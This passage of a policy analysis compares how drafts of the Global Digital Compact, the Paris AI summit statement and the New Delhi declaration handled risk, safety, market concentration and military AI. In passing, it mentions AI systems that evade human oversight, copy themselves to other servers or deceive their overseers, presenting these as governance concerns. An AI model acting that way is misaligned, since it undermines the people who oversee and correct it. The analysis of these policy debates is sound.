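| What the panel assesses | Risk and opportunity | Risk and opportunity | Impact and risk | Impact, risk and opportunity |
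| Concentrated market power | Absent | Included | Included | Included |
| Concentrated data | Absent | Included | Included, with a narrower cause | Deleted |
| Military uses | AI safety work is "non-military" | Not mentioned | Excluded in separate passages | Excluded from the whole Compact |
| "Risk" in the AI section | 5 times | 7 times | 5 times | 4 times |
| "Safety" in the AI section | 6 times | 5 times | Twice | Once |

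The counts include "risk-based" and "risk management" but not the stock phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which is in every version.

In the AI section, governments mostly used the word "risk" without naming specific risks. They promised to mitigate and assess risks and to take a "risk-based approach". The specific harms in the section are to jobs, added in Rev.1, and to the environment, added in Rev.2. Elsewhere in the Compact, governments linked AI to deceptive content and threats to privacy. The adopted text does not mention the fear that AI systems could escape human control.

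### What the AI section lost and gained

The word "safety" almost disappeared during drafting. In the zero draft, experts from "government AI safety institutes" would attend an annual dialogue and promote standards developed at "national AI Safety Summits". Both phrases referred to the process that began at Bletchley, in which most UN members had no part, and the co-facilitators dropped both in the draft of 15 May. They kept an exchange of "good practices on AI safety" in the dialogue, but Rev.2 changed this to practices on "AI governance". Rev.3 replaced a promise to support "safety standards as well as risk management" with one that governments would share "best practices" and promote "common understanding". The word remains only in a request that standards bodies "uphold safety", along with reliability, sustainability and human rights.

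Under the zero draft, the panel's scientists would report every six months and "as necessary, provide early warning", but the early-warning role was removed after six weeks. It would have let them alert governments between reports if they found, for example, that several new models could copy themselves to other servers. This was the closest any draft came to preparing for an AI emergency. Governments had no general objection to the phrase, since a passage on "disaster early-warning" survived in the chapter on data. They may have disliked a UN panel raising alarms about AI, or just wanted the panel to have a smaller role.

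Rev.1 was stronger in one respect, because it allowed the panel to contribute to "mitigation measures" as well as assess risks. The United Nations draft of 26 June omitted that phrase. Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024) notes that the same draft also replaced promoting "scientific consensus" with promoting "scientific understanding". The panel could then describe several positions on loss of control without saying how far scientists agree, which promoting consensus would have required.

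Language on human oversight became stronger during the negotiations. The zero draft doesn't mention it. Rev.1 includes a general principle of "effective human oversight", and Rev.2 adds a promise by governments to promote "robust human oversight of AI systems". This promise is firmly worded and appears in the commitments, not the opening. But the Compact doesn't explain why oversight is needed. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers had described AI models that could evade human oversight, but the Compact's wording could equally refer to an official checking an automated decision on a welfare claim.

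### From "for humanity" to "for the benefit of humanity"

The zero draft's objective came from the UN Secretary-General. *A Global Digital Compact*, a United Nations policy brief from May 2023, listed governing AI "for humanity" as one of three urgent areas for cooperation. The Secretary-General's advisory body later used nearly the same words as the title of its report.

The co-facilitators rewrote the objective in Rev.1, and Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024) listed the change among the most important in that draft. The new verb matters more than the new ending, because governments that "govern" AI take responsibility for the technology itself, while governments that "enhance international governance" promise to improve a set of arrangements, which they could do by taking part in better-organised meetings. Other organizations already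 run many of these arrangements.

"For the benefit of humanity" puts more emphasis on gains, while "for humanity" could also mean protecting people from harm. This is weak evidence that negotiators wanted to play down risk, because in the same revision the co-facilitators moved "new risks for humanity" from paragraph 43 to paragraph 3, where more people would read it. However, in the sentence after it, Rev.2 replaced a responsibility to "anticipate and mitigate risks" with a need to "identify and mitigate" them. This is weaker because a risk can be identified after it has already hurt someone.

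The description of the UN's role weakened at the same time. In the zero draft, governments recognized its "central role" in supporting international AI governance. The role became "vital" in Rev.1, "critical" in Rev.2 and only "important" in Rev.3. Many governments accepted that AI needed international attention but did not want the UN in charge of it. The new objective suited them because it does not specify who should govern AI.

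### Concentrated power enters the text

Rev.1 contains a new principle under which inclusion in the digital economy depends on "tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". "Inclusion" became "meaningful inclusion" in Rev.2 and "equitable and meaningful inclusion" in Rev.3, but the rest of the clause did not change. None of the summit or G7 texts from 2023 and May 2024 has anything comparable.

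The principle only partly matches the definition of market concentration. "Market power" normally refers to companies, but "technological capacity" could also refer to countries, so a diplomat from a poor country might think first of the gap between their own laboratories and those of the United States or China. The clause is outside the AI section and covers the whole digital economy, including search engines and online shops. But a few companies' control of chips, data and computing power clearly falls within it.

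Governments did not promise to do the "tackling" that they wrote inclusion requires. They undertook to "aim to ensure" that the benefits of cooperation are fairly distributed. Rev.3 also calls for policies that "promote fair competition", a phrase that competition authorities could use more easily.

Rev.3 dropped a second passage, on the causes of data concentration. Rev.1 had attributed "asymmetric concentrations of data and capacities to use it" to differing regulations, "conflicting incentives" and fast, data-driven technological change. Rev.2 attributed them only to uncoordinated data governance and regulation, which removed companies' incentives from the explanation. Surasky lists the passage among the deletions.

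The published drafts are clean revisions, so they do not show which delegation asked for either passage. At least one government probably requested the market power clause, because it first appeared after governments had commented on the zero draft.

### The broken silence

Markovski (2024), who follows the UN for ICANN, reported multiple objections to Rev.3 before the silence deadline of 16 July. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024) counted more than ten objecting states, including the EU's members, the United States, Russia and the G77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries. Surasky adds Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and calls the decision to use the silence procedure "diplomatically unwise".

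These governments seldom want the same thing from a UN text, so they are unlikely to have shared a single complaint.

| Stage | Known objectors | Known grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rev.3, 16 July | The EU, the US, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Russia, the G77 and others | Internet governance, data, the plans for AI governance, new institutions and follow-up |
| Rev.4, 29 August | Russia and G77 members including India, Eritrea and Iran | References to human rights and criticism of internet shutdowns |
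| Adoption, 22 September | Russia, with Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria | UN involvement in countries' domestic affairs |

AI was one of the disputed subjects in July. Surasky reports that governments reopened paragraphs 49 to 56, which cover most of the AI section, including the panel and the dialogue. The known objections were about institutions. According to DENIC, Western critics objected to the new bodies and processes proposed in the chapters on data, AI and follow-up, and wanted more support for the Internet Governance Forum, an existing UN meeting open to companies and civil society as well as governments. None of the available accounts mentions a government objecting to a warning about AI or asking for a stronger one.

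The G77's reasons are less clear. Surasky describes disagreements within the group and says developing countries wanted AI treated as a global good. Money may also have mattered. The zero draft proposed a global AI fund with a target of $100 million at its launch in 2025. Rev.2 kept the fund but not the amount, and Rev.3 replaced it with an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options". Rev.3 also dropped a sentence on the "adequate, sufficient and predictable" means needed to close digital divides. Both cuts would have annoyed countries that expected to receive the money, although neither DENIC nor Surasky gives this as the reason for the G77's objection.

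Outside groups had similar priorities. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, reviewed the draft clause by clause in its *Global Digital Compact Rev.3 Matrix* (2024). It proposed deleting five paragraphs on follow-up, mainly to avoid creating new UN processes. Its only specific change to the AI section was to give more credit to work by companies, universities and civil society. ECNL and other civil society groups framed their concerns in terms of human rights. The policy analyst Konstantinos Komaitis, whom Surasky quotes, called the human rights section "a gift to any country that seeks to evade its human rights obligations".

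DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024) explains that when a government breaks silence by objecting to a draft, negotiators reopen only the passages in dispute. This protected the clause on market power in paragraph 8, because that paragraph's principles were not among the main subjects that Surasky lists as reopened. The procedure also made additions harder, since a delegation that wanted the word "catastrophic" in the opening would have had to reopen a paragraph that others considered settled.

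The remaining arguments had even less to do with AI. Rev.3 required any restrictions on internet access to be legal, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory. Rev.4 required only that they follow national legislation that complies with international law. India, Eritrea, Iran and Russia were among those who broke silence again, and the co-facilitators weakened the passage on shutdowns further in the 6 September version.

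Russia made a last attempt to amend the Pact for the Future at the summit itself. Its amendment would have barred the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of states, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). The Republic of the Congo moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and governments then adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote. China abstained on the motion but welcomed the Compact the next day, stating that the UN should be the "main channel" for global digital governance.

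### Why market power fared better than catastrophe

The clause on market concentration had natural supporters among developing countries, which make up most of the UN's membership. Few of them have companies that build advanced AI. They have long asked for a larger share of the digital economy, and the clause describes concentrated power as an obstacle to that. These countries had much less influence over the wording at Bletchley, where the UK chose the guests and wrote the draft.

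The clause was also easy to accept because it was a general statement among the principles. It does not name a company or a country, propose a regulator or call for the breakup of a business. An American diplomat could interpret it as support for competition, which the United States favours in principle, and a Chinese diplomat could interpret it as a complaint about American companies. The deleted passage on data was riskier because it explained why concentration had happened and belonged to a chapter that several governments were already fighting over.

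Language about catastrophe had no similar advantage. The co-facilitators had not put it in the zero draft, so a government would have had to propose it. It also lacked support from agreed UN language. In March 2024, less than two weeks before the zero draft came out, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI and sustainable development, which Natorski quotes alongside the Bletchley Declaration. In it, the Assembly warned that improper or malicious use of AI "could pose potential risks and challenges", which is much milder than Bletchley's "catastrophic". Anyone who thought the stronger wording excessive could cite this resolution, which all UN members had just accepted.

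The governments most likely to propose the word "catastrophic" could use it in other forums. Ten of them met at the leaders' session in Seoul six days after Rev.1 appeared, but even there they did not repeat it. Several also wanted to limit the UN's role in governing AI. A UN warning of catastrophe would have strengthened the case for a powerful UN panel, so governments that opposed new institutions had little reason to seek such a warning. This explanation is an inference from their objections, and no delegation is on record as giving it.

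The comparison has limits. Negotiators added one clause on market concentration and removed another, and the remaining clause created no programme of work. The panel, however, has a mandate to assess risk, so its members could study catastrophic harm even though the Compact does not mention it.

### Military AI

The zero draft refers to standards on "non-military AI safety". Rev.1 does not mention the military. Rev.2 uses "non-military domain" in passages on cybersecurity and in the AI section. In Rev.3, the co-facilitators put a single limit in paragraph 4 that restricts the objectives and commitments of the whole Compact to the non-military domain.

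The same draft also dropped a reference to international humanitarian law, which covers armed conflict, and a warning that digital technologies could "amplify risks for international peace and security" by helping people manipulate information. The reference had been added only in Rev.2. Surasky found the changes concerning. They are consistent with the new limit, since a text that leaves out military uses has less need to discuss the law of war, but the limit explains the second cut less well because civilians often manipulate information too.

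The Friedrich Naumann Foundation lists military use of technology and cross-border data flows among the sensitive issues on which states clashed. Excluding military use may have helped get the Compact adopted. Governments were also discussing autonomous weapons elsewhere, and DENIC reports that a round of talks in Geneva in August 2024 ended without progress.

The Compact's exclusion of military AI leaves out an important part of the subject, since military systems are among those through which AI could cause a catastrophe, as the UK's discussion paper for Bletchley had pointed out. If a country connected AI to its missile defences and then could not override it, that would be a very dangerous loss of control, but the Compact would not cover it. The exclusion does not explain why civilian dangers are also missing, because an AI company could lose control of a model without any military involvement.

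### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

Governments left most details of the panel and the dialogue to a separate resolution, which they began negotiating in January 2025. The zero draft, as quoted by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), asked the panel for scientific assessments of the "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" of AI and for "timely and adaptive outputs" to keep up with rapid advances. The request for timely outputs restored a little of the urgency that the Compact had lost by dropping "early warning", and the word "capabilities" would have given the panel a clear reason to examine what the most advanced models could do. However, the draft singled out gaps in countries' capacity and biases in models as the problems.

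Much of the negotiation was about who would choose the scientists and how they would report. According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the revision replaced an independent appointment committee with an open call by the Secretary-General, who would recommend 40 members to the General Assembly. The panel would update the Assembly once a year, whereas the previous draft had required two reports. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), by the digital rights group Global Partners Digital, expressed serious doubts about whether the new bodies would be transparent, effective and based on human rights.

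The exclusion of military AI also returned. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that negotiators added an explicit statement of it in June. By July, it was in the opening paragraph of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), where governments specified that the panel and the dialogue "do not refer to artificial intelligence for military purposes".

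The General Assembly adopted the resolution in August 2025, asking the panel to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and to write an annual summary that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. The resolution omits the separate reference to capabilities. It lists human oversight among the topics for the dialogue but does not mention loss of control, catastrophe or market concentration. Risk therefore returned only in general terms, as a subject for scientists.

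The resolution scheduled the first full dialogue for Geneva in July 2026, with the panel's report as an input. The dialogue was meant for governments and others to discuss cooperation and share what they had learned, so a delegate who warned there about losing control of AI would not have been proposing text for other countries to adopt. The mandate allowed such a warning but did not require one, and the mandate alone does not show whether anyone gave one. Governments will have another chance to negotiate wording when they review the Compact in 2027. CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) reports that under the July 2025 draft, the co-facilitators of that review would have led the next talks on AI governance.

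## The Paris AI Action Summit statement, February 2025

Paris was the first AI summit where governments endorsed wording against market concentration. Among the earlier texts, only the Global Digital Compact has anything similar. The Paris statement omits two warnings that governments had accepted at previous summits: Bletchley's reference to "catastrophic" harm and the Seoul ministers' description of AI models that evade human oversight. The earliest public draft, dated twelve days before the statement came out, already included the wording on market concentration and lacked both warnings.

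### Three versions

Transformer published the 30 January draft in the week before the summit. The Council of the European Union sent its member states a version on 7 February, and the French president's office, the Élysée, released the adopted text on 11 February.

| Subject | Draft, 30 January | EU Council version, 7 February | Adopted text, 11 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, in any wording | Absent | Absent | Absent |
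| "Catastrophic" or "existential" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Market concentration | "avoiding market concentration" | Same | Same |
| Risks named | "risks of AI to information integrity" | Same | Same |
| Other work on AI governance | "take notes of efforts and discussions" | "worked towards a mapping of existing areas" | "take notes of efforts and discussions" |
| Countries taking part | "XX" | "XX" | "over 100" |
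| Limit to civil uses of AI | Not in the published copy | In a footnote | In a footnote |

The word "risks" appears once in the statement, which Olson, in *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough*, counts at 799 words. It is in a paragraph on "Trust and Safety", where governments promise to "keep addressing" AI's risks to information integrity. Technology companies use "trust and safety" for the work of keeping fraud, abuse and false content off their platforms, so the heading fits the one risk named under it. The statement also covers jobs, energy use and inequality between countries, but describes them as "impacts" and "divides".

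Only one sentence on governance differs between the versions, and there the adopted text oddly returns to the wording of 30 January. The "mapping" in the EU's version was a real project, described by Singh and Verdier in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*. A working group of 29 states and 23 companies and organizations spent seven months charting the field. The group also compiled a review of existing initiatives, but its rapporteurs decided not to publish it because they could not verify what the organizers had told them. The hosts may have thought it unwise to mention a mapping that few people could read, although Singh and Verdier, who chaired the group for India and France, don't connect the change in wording to the decision not to publish.

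EU governments had approved the text with the "mapping" sentence on 6 February. The hosts could therefore still change a sentence after that date, but they did not add a warning.

### What the drafts leave open

The text as of 30 January contained no warning about catastrophe or loss of control. The drafts that EU delegations discussed on 14 and 21 January are not public, so it is unclear whether an earlier version included one.

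The Council of the European Union recorded that the final version had been revised to reflect delegations' feedback. That version is almost identical to the 30 January draft, so most of the changes delegations obtained were probably already in that draft. If a government asked for a stronger or weaker warning, it most likely did so in the first four weeks of January.

After that, EU governments had little room to ask for changes. The Council of the European Union's *Written Procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows that on 5 February each government had until noon the next day to answer yes or no, a deadline the Council later extended by some hours. A government that objected to the absence of the word "catastrophic" could vote against the entire statement or attach a comment, as Italy did on another subject, but it could not propose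 an amendment.

Critics attacked the leaked draft before governments adopted the statement, so the organizers must have known about the omission, but they left the wording unchanged. According to The Journal, Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, complained that the draft did not mention those risks or contain "concrete proposals" for keeping powerful systems controllable. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that his institute urged countries not to sign.

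### "Avoiding market concentration"

The phrase belongs to the third of six priorities that the signatories "affirmed". The priority is to make innovation thrive by creating good conditions for it and "avoiding market concentration driving industrial recovery and development". Read literally, the English could mean that concentration drives the recovery. Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), a French translation, makes clear that avoiding concentration is meant to help industry recover. Digital Watch prints the English with a comma after "concentration", which also makes this clear.

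Delegations that argue over a clause word by word tend to remove mistakes like this. This one remained in all three versions, which is a small sign that nobody was contesting the phrase by the end of January.

The Paris wording is more direct than the Compact's because it refers specifically to AI rather than to the digital economy in general. But it is also weaker, because "avoiding" suggests that concentration lies in the future, whereas governments at the UN acknowledged that it already exists when they wrote of "tackling existing concentrations". Bengio's Safety Report had also just stated as fact that a few companies dominate the market for general-purpose AI.

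The signatories' reason for avoiding concentration was also narrow. They treated it as a problem for innovation and industrial growth, whereas the UN's advisory body had raised concerns about power and wealth, and the UK's discussion paper for Bletchley had raised concerns about surveillance and democratic norms. A government with AI companies of its own can accept the Paris argument more easily, since it can read the sentence as support for those companies.

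The statement contains no measure against market concentration. Its nearest practical step is a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator". Nine countries, including France, Germany, India and Kenya, founded it to support shared data, computing power, models and training. These resources might help a start-up or a university depend less on the largest companies, but the plan would not restrict what those companies do.

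Some people who wanted a stronger text on safety disliked the phrase "market concentration". In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Zvi listed it alongside "the job market" as something the drafters cared about more than the actual risks of AI.

### What France wanted

France built the summit around five topics: AI for the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI (which included safety), and global governance. Loss of control had its own roundtable at Bletchley, but in Paris it came up mainly at side events, some of which had no connection with the French government.

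France also wanted investment. CSIS contrasts Bletchley, where the UK limited attendance to about 100 people, with Paris, where more than 1,000 came and President Emmanuel Macron announced over €109 billion in investment commitments for AI. A warning that AI might cause a catastrophe would have fitted badly with that announcement.

Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" for which there was "no evidence". Her words in the interview were somewhat narrower. She used "science fiction" to describe the mood in late 2023, and said there was no evidence for the risk, at that time, of an AI system escaping human control. She was blunter in her opening remarks at the summit, where she criticized the "exaggerated fears" of people who focus on AI safety, according to Roose's *5 Notes from the Big Paris A.I. Summit*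 (2025).

A lack of evidence about current systems is a weak reason to leave out a future risk. The Safety Report, published less than two weeks earlier, had recorded that experts were divided over loss of control. An envoy who disagreed with the more worried experts could still have let the statement mention that they existed. The statement does not refer to the Safety Report, although France was among the countries that had agreed to support the report. It refers instead to the UN's planned scientific panel.

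France's interest in open models may help explain what the statement included and left out. One of its three guiding principles focuses on "open AI models in compliance with countries frameworks". eTrade for all notes that France used the summit to celebrate Mistral, a French company known for open models. Cuéllar had pointed out after Bletchley that such models could limit concentration but are easier to misuse. A warning about catastrophic misuse therefore gives governments a reason to restrict them, so a host that wanted to promote open models would have had reason to mention concentration and leave out catastrophe.

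This is an inference from France's interests, and there is little evidence for a more specific version of it. Shakeel Hashim, the journalist who obtained the draft, suggested that Mistral's co-founder Cédric O, who used to work with Macron, might be responsible for the summit's direction. Zvi repeats the suggestion and concludes that the company had captured the French government. The connection shows that Mistral had access, but not that anyone there influenced the wording. France also had a broader motive, since European governments of every kind wanted to rely less on American and Chinese AI.

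### What Washington reportedly asked for

During the summit, The Times reported that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. Ó hÉigeartaigh repeats the report in his commentary for RUSI. Zvi also writes that the American delegation demanded the omissions, but he seems to be relying on the same report.

The statement meets only one of the three demands. It does not mention existential risk. The environment appears in its title, among its six priorities and in a plan with the International Energy Agency for an observatory on AI's energy use. The statement also mentions the UN General Assembly, the Global Digital Compact and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, twice each.

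France more likely left out existential risk because it had no wish to write about it than because it wanted to please Washington. If the report of this American demand is accurate, France gave up nothing it wanted by meeting it. If France had been removing language to please Washington, it is strange that it kept two subjects that run through the whole text.

The dates do not show whether the Trump administration was responsible for the lack of a warning, but the draft of 14 January 2025 would. That draft is the first version EU governments are known to have discussed. The administration took office six days later, on 20 January, ten days before the leaked draft. If the 14 January draft already lacked a warning, the new administration cannot have been the cause. If it contained one, there was just enough time for an American objection to get it removed before the leaked draft.

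Whatever the reason for the omission, it did not win an American signature.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign

The United States gave no formal explanation for not signing. Most accounts rely on Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit, in which he warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) also quotes his insistence that AI must stay free of "ideological bias". An official from a signatory country who was present for the talks told the Financial Times, for *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. CSIS also points to the statement's references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. An analysis in Worldcrunch argues that the disagreement was about worldview, so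 different wording would not have helped.

None of these accounts gives the phrase on market concentration as a reason. Vance made a similar point himself, warning against an AI industry "dominated by massive players" and against large companies that ask for safety rules to protect their position. In *The Paris AI Summit*, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green doubted that the administration would act on this, because it had replaced a competition regulator known for taking on big technology companies. But a government can accept a phrase without planning to act on it. By early 2025, France, China and the American vice president could all express opposition to concentrated power over AI, each with different companies in mind.

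The UK's explanation was almost the opposite of the American one. A spokesperson said the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* adds that the spokesperson said the government agreed with much of the text. Irish Examiner's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on 'inclusive' AI* reports that the UK joined a coalition on sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity at the same summit, so it evidently did not share the American dislike of environmental language. When asked whether Britain was following the US, the prime minister's spokesperson said they were "not aware of the US reasons".

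The UK may have wanted stronger wording on severe risks. Later that month it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, quoted in MacCarthy's *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* (2025), lists chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime as the institute's concerns, none of which the Paris statement mentions. The statement also leaves out loss of control and catastrophe, although Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" (quoted by Ó hÉigeartaigh).

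There is also evidence against this explanation. Someone close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with a complaint that it did too little. Tasioulas and colleagues attribute the refusal to a wish to stay close to the United States and a preference for lighter regulation. Downing Street did not say which passages it objected to, according to OODA Loop's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The official reason deserves more weight because the spokesperson gave it on the record, while the "too restrictive" remark is anonymous. But the spokesperson's statement does not show that the UK ever asked France to put catastrophe or loss of control into the text.

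### How many countries signed

Published counts of signatories differ because the Élysée first released a faulty list. It has 73 numbered entries, names Estonia twice, leaves out Cambodia, and includes a French university and the American AI company Hugging Face. Tasioulas and colleagues' figure of 57 states matches this list if Estonia is counted once. HCAMag's article gives both 60 and 64 signatories.

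The corrected list has 60 names: 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. It appears in the Élysée's French text and in the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and is the best evidence of who had signed at the summit. Climate Action's count of 61 countries may include governments that joined afterwards, since the Élysée had said that more might sign in the following hours.

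Of the 27 countries whose ministers endorsed the Seoul statement in May 2024, 21 are on the corrected Paris list, and Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the UK and the US are not. The 21 governments had no general objection to a warning about models that evade human oversight, but they signed a text without one. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) describes the new statement as building on those from Bletchley and Seoul. The Paris statement does "commend" the two earlier summits, but it only "notes" the voluntary commitments made there and does not repeat their warnings or mention the Seoul plan for risk thresholds.

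### A missed opportunity or a welcome correction?

Critics with different complaints described the result in nearly the same words. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI called the draft a "wasted opportunity", "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". They objected that AI had become much more capable since Bletchley while governments were writing less about its dangers. Wildeford's *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* makes a similar point about the Safety Report, which offered scientific evidence of emerging risks but was presented at one of many side events.

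Tasioulas and colleagues also put "missed opportunity" in their title, but they meant democracies' failure to agree on how to regulate AI. They called the text itself a "welcome shift" away from existential threats and toward human rights, sustainability, inclusion and the future of work. They also thought its priority on market concentration raised the right question, which is whether societies should tolerate an AI economy dominated by a few powerful companies. MacCarthy, a Georgetown University scholar of technology policy, was more emphatic. He considered existential risk a far-fetched distraction and thought the US and the UK had missed an opportunity by not signing a document that would have helped marginalize the idea.

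Real dangers mostly did not replace the speculative ones dropped from the statement, which weakens the case that the change was a correction. Of the risks MacCarthy himself calls "real and urgent" (chemical and biological weapons, disinformation and cyberattacks), the Paris statement covers only disinformation. On jobs and energy, governments promised observatories to study the effects. Nick Moës of The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, told Transformer that the energy observatory was an "important step forward", but he also wanted stronger international efforts against systemic risks and harms to particular groups. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit, found the discussion of current harms "notably muted" as well.

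The Paris statement does not contain the words "bias", "privacy" or "fairness". The Bletchley Declaration names all three and calls them critically important, even though critics accused that summit of neglecting present harms in favour of science fiction.

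## The New Delhi declaration, February 2026

The words "risk", "safety", "control", "catastrophic" and "concentration" do not appear in the New Delhi declaration. A year earlier in Paris, governments had named one risk, to information integrity, and endorsed a phrase about avoiding market concentration. The United States and the United Kingdom, which refused to sign the Paris statement, both endorsed the New Delhi text.

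### From the February drafts to the adopted text

The earliest public version is the revised draft that the Council of the European Union sent to its member states on 10 February 2026. Three days later it sent them another version, which appears in *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (Council of the EU, 2026). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the adopted text with a list of endorsers.

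| Subject | Draft, 10 February | Version of 13 February | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control, in any wording | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| "Catastrophic" or "existential" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Market concentration | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| "Risk" or "safety" | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Heading on trust | "Secure and Trusted AI" | Same | Same |
| "Voluntary" | 10 times | 10 times | 10 times |
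| Link to other initiatives | "In complimentarily with" | Same | "In complementarity with" |
| Shared understanding | "we will work to fostering" | Same | "we will work to foster" |
| Participants | "(number) countries" | Same | "countries" |
| Endorsers | "A", "B" and "C" | Same | Named |

The only other differences are a comma and the British spelling of "centred". All of these changes are copy edits, so the wording was in effect settled nine days before leaders met on 19 February.

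Little is known about what happened before that. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) is a restricted document dated 15 January, but its title shows that the European Commission was preparing to join talks on a declaration. EU delegates were due to discuss this on 22 January. The February draft was already a revision, so any argument over a warning about AI probably took place before 10 February.

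The declaration states only one drawback of AI, its growing demand for energy, infrastructure and natural resources. A passage on retraining workers implies that AI will change jobs, but does not say that anyone might lose one. The declaration does not mention the Bletchley, Seoul or Paris summits. It also does not mention the International AI Safety Report, although India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had written a foreword to the second edition.

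The drafters were careful to rule out any obligation. The text uses "voluntary" ten times and "non-binding" three times, and it labels even a guidance note "voluntary". Governments use the neutral phrase "take note of" six times when referring to the summit's charters, platforms and playbooks.

### How "safe" became "secure"

India organised the summit's preparations around seven working groups. One was the "Safe & Trusted AI Working Group", according to the government release *IIT Madras and IndiaAI Mission to Host Global Conclave* (Press Information Bureau, 9 December 2025). The release also describes plans for an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of datasets, tests and governance resources for developing countries.

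Two days later the group met in Chennai. CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025) lists a keynote, a panel and a closed-door discussion on the AI Safety Commons. Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, chaired the group, with Yoichi Iida as co-chair for Japan. The proposed panelists included people from the UK's AI Security Institute, Microsoft and Anthropic.

Both names changed between 11 December and 10 February. By then, the heading in the draft declaration was "Secure and Trusted AI", and the AI Safety Commons had become the "Trusted AI Commons". IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of summit documents, also uses the new name for the Commons. It is unknown who asked for the change, or whether any earlier draft of the declaration contained "safe".

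MLex's *India AI summit declaration calls for democratizing AI resources, trustworthy tech* (2026) reported on 20 February that, under a draft the EU was considering, countries would cooperate on ensuring that AI is "safe and trustworthy". "Safe" is probably MLex's paraphrase rather than evidence that the word survived longer, because both versions that EU governments are known to have received by then have "secure" instead.

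India used the word "safety" elsewhere. On 15 February, The Tribune's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) described India's guidelines for "Safe and Trusted AI Innovation". IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* quotes Vaishnaw on "mitigating risks" and on putting "human safety and dignity" at the heart of AI. Since the host had no general objection to "safety", the change may have been made to satisfy another government.

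If any country objected to "safety" in the declaration, the United States is the obvious candidate. In June 2025 it turned its AI Safety Institute into a Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) at the think tank Carnegie India recount in *For People, Planet, and Progress*. But the UK had also taken "safety" out of its institute's name, and India may have changed the wording because it expected an objection that nobody had raised. Singh and colleagues write that India did not push for "safety" in the declaration, but they do not say whether anyone opposed it. They count 15 references to safety in the Bletchley text, 14 in the Seoul Declaration and 6 in the Paris statement.

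Security usually means protection against an attacker, while safety also covers harm that a system causes without one. If a hospital's AI system is well protected against hackers but recommends the wrong dose of a drug, it is secure but not safe. Governments also called for AI to be "trustworthy and robust", which would cover some failures of that kind.

"Secure" is not always the milder word. The British and American institutes now concentrate on national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological threats, so officials in either country could take the word to refer to very serious dangers. A security engineer could even take it to cover loss of control, by treating an AI system that evades its overseers as an intruder. But governments described no such threat in the declaration. They wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important",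 without specifying what these are aspects of.

The group's practical work changed less than its vocabulary. The Trusted AI Commons is an open repository of "technical AI safety resources", according to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from an Indian policy research centre. It includes benchmarks, auditing tools and frameworks for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A procurement officer in Tanzania, for example, could use a shared benchmark to check whether an AI system treats applicants fairly before the government buys it. India will provide a small secretariat, and an informal steering group will meet twice a year.

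CPPR reports that 22 countries and UNICEF had endorsed the Commons by February, including Brazil, France, Japan and the UK but not the United States. The declaration's endorsers, which include the United States, only "recognize the development" of the Commons.

Ravindran has since answered the criticism that India abandoned safety. The Carnegie Endowment presents an interview with him as a correction to the view that the summit "left frontier risks behind". The Commons supports his argument, since it could easily include a test for models that deceive their overseers. But a repository only helps people who choose to use it, and a government that read only the declaration would not learn why it might need such a test.

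### Access to AI and control over it

The first theme in the body of the declaration is "Democratizing AI Resources". Under this heading, governments recognize the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible, so that all countries can develop and use AI. They do not say why the resources are hard to get or who holds them.

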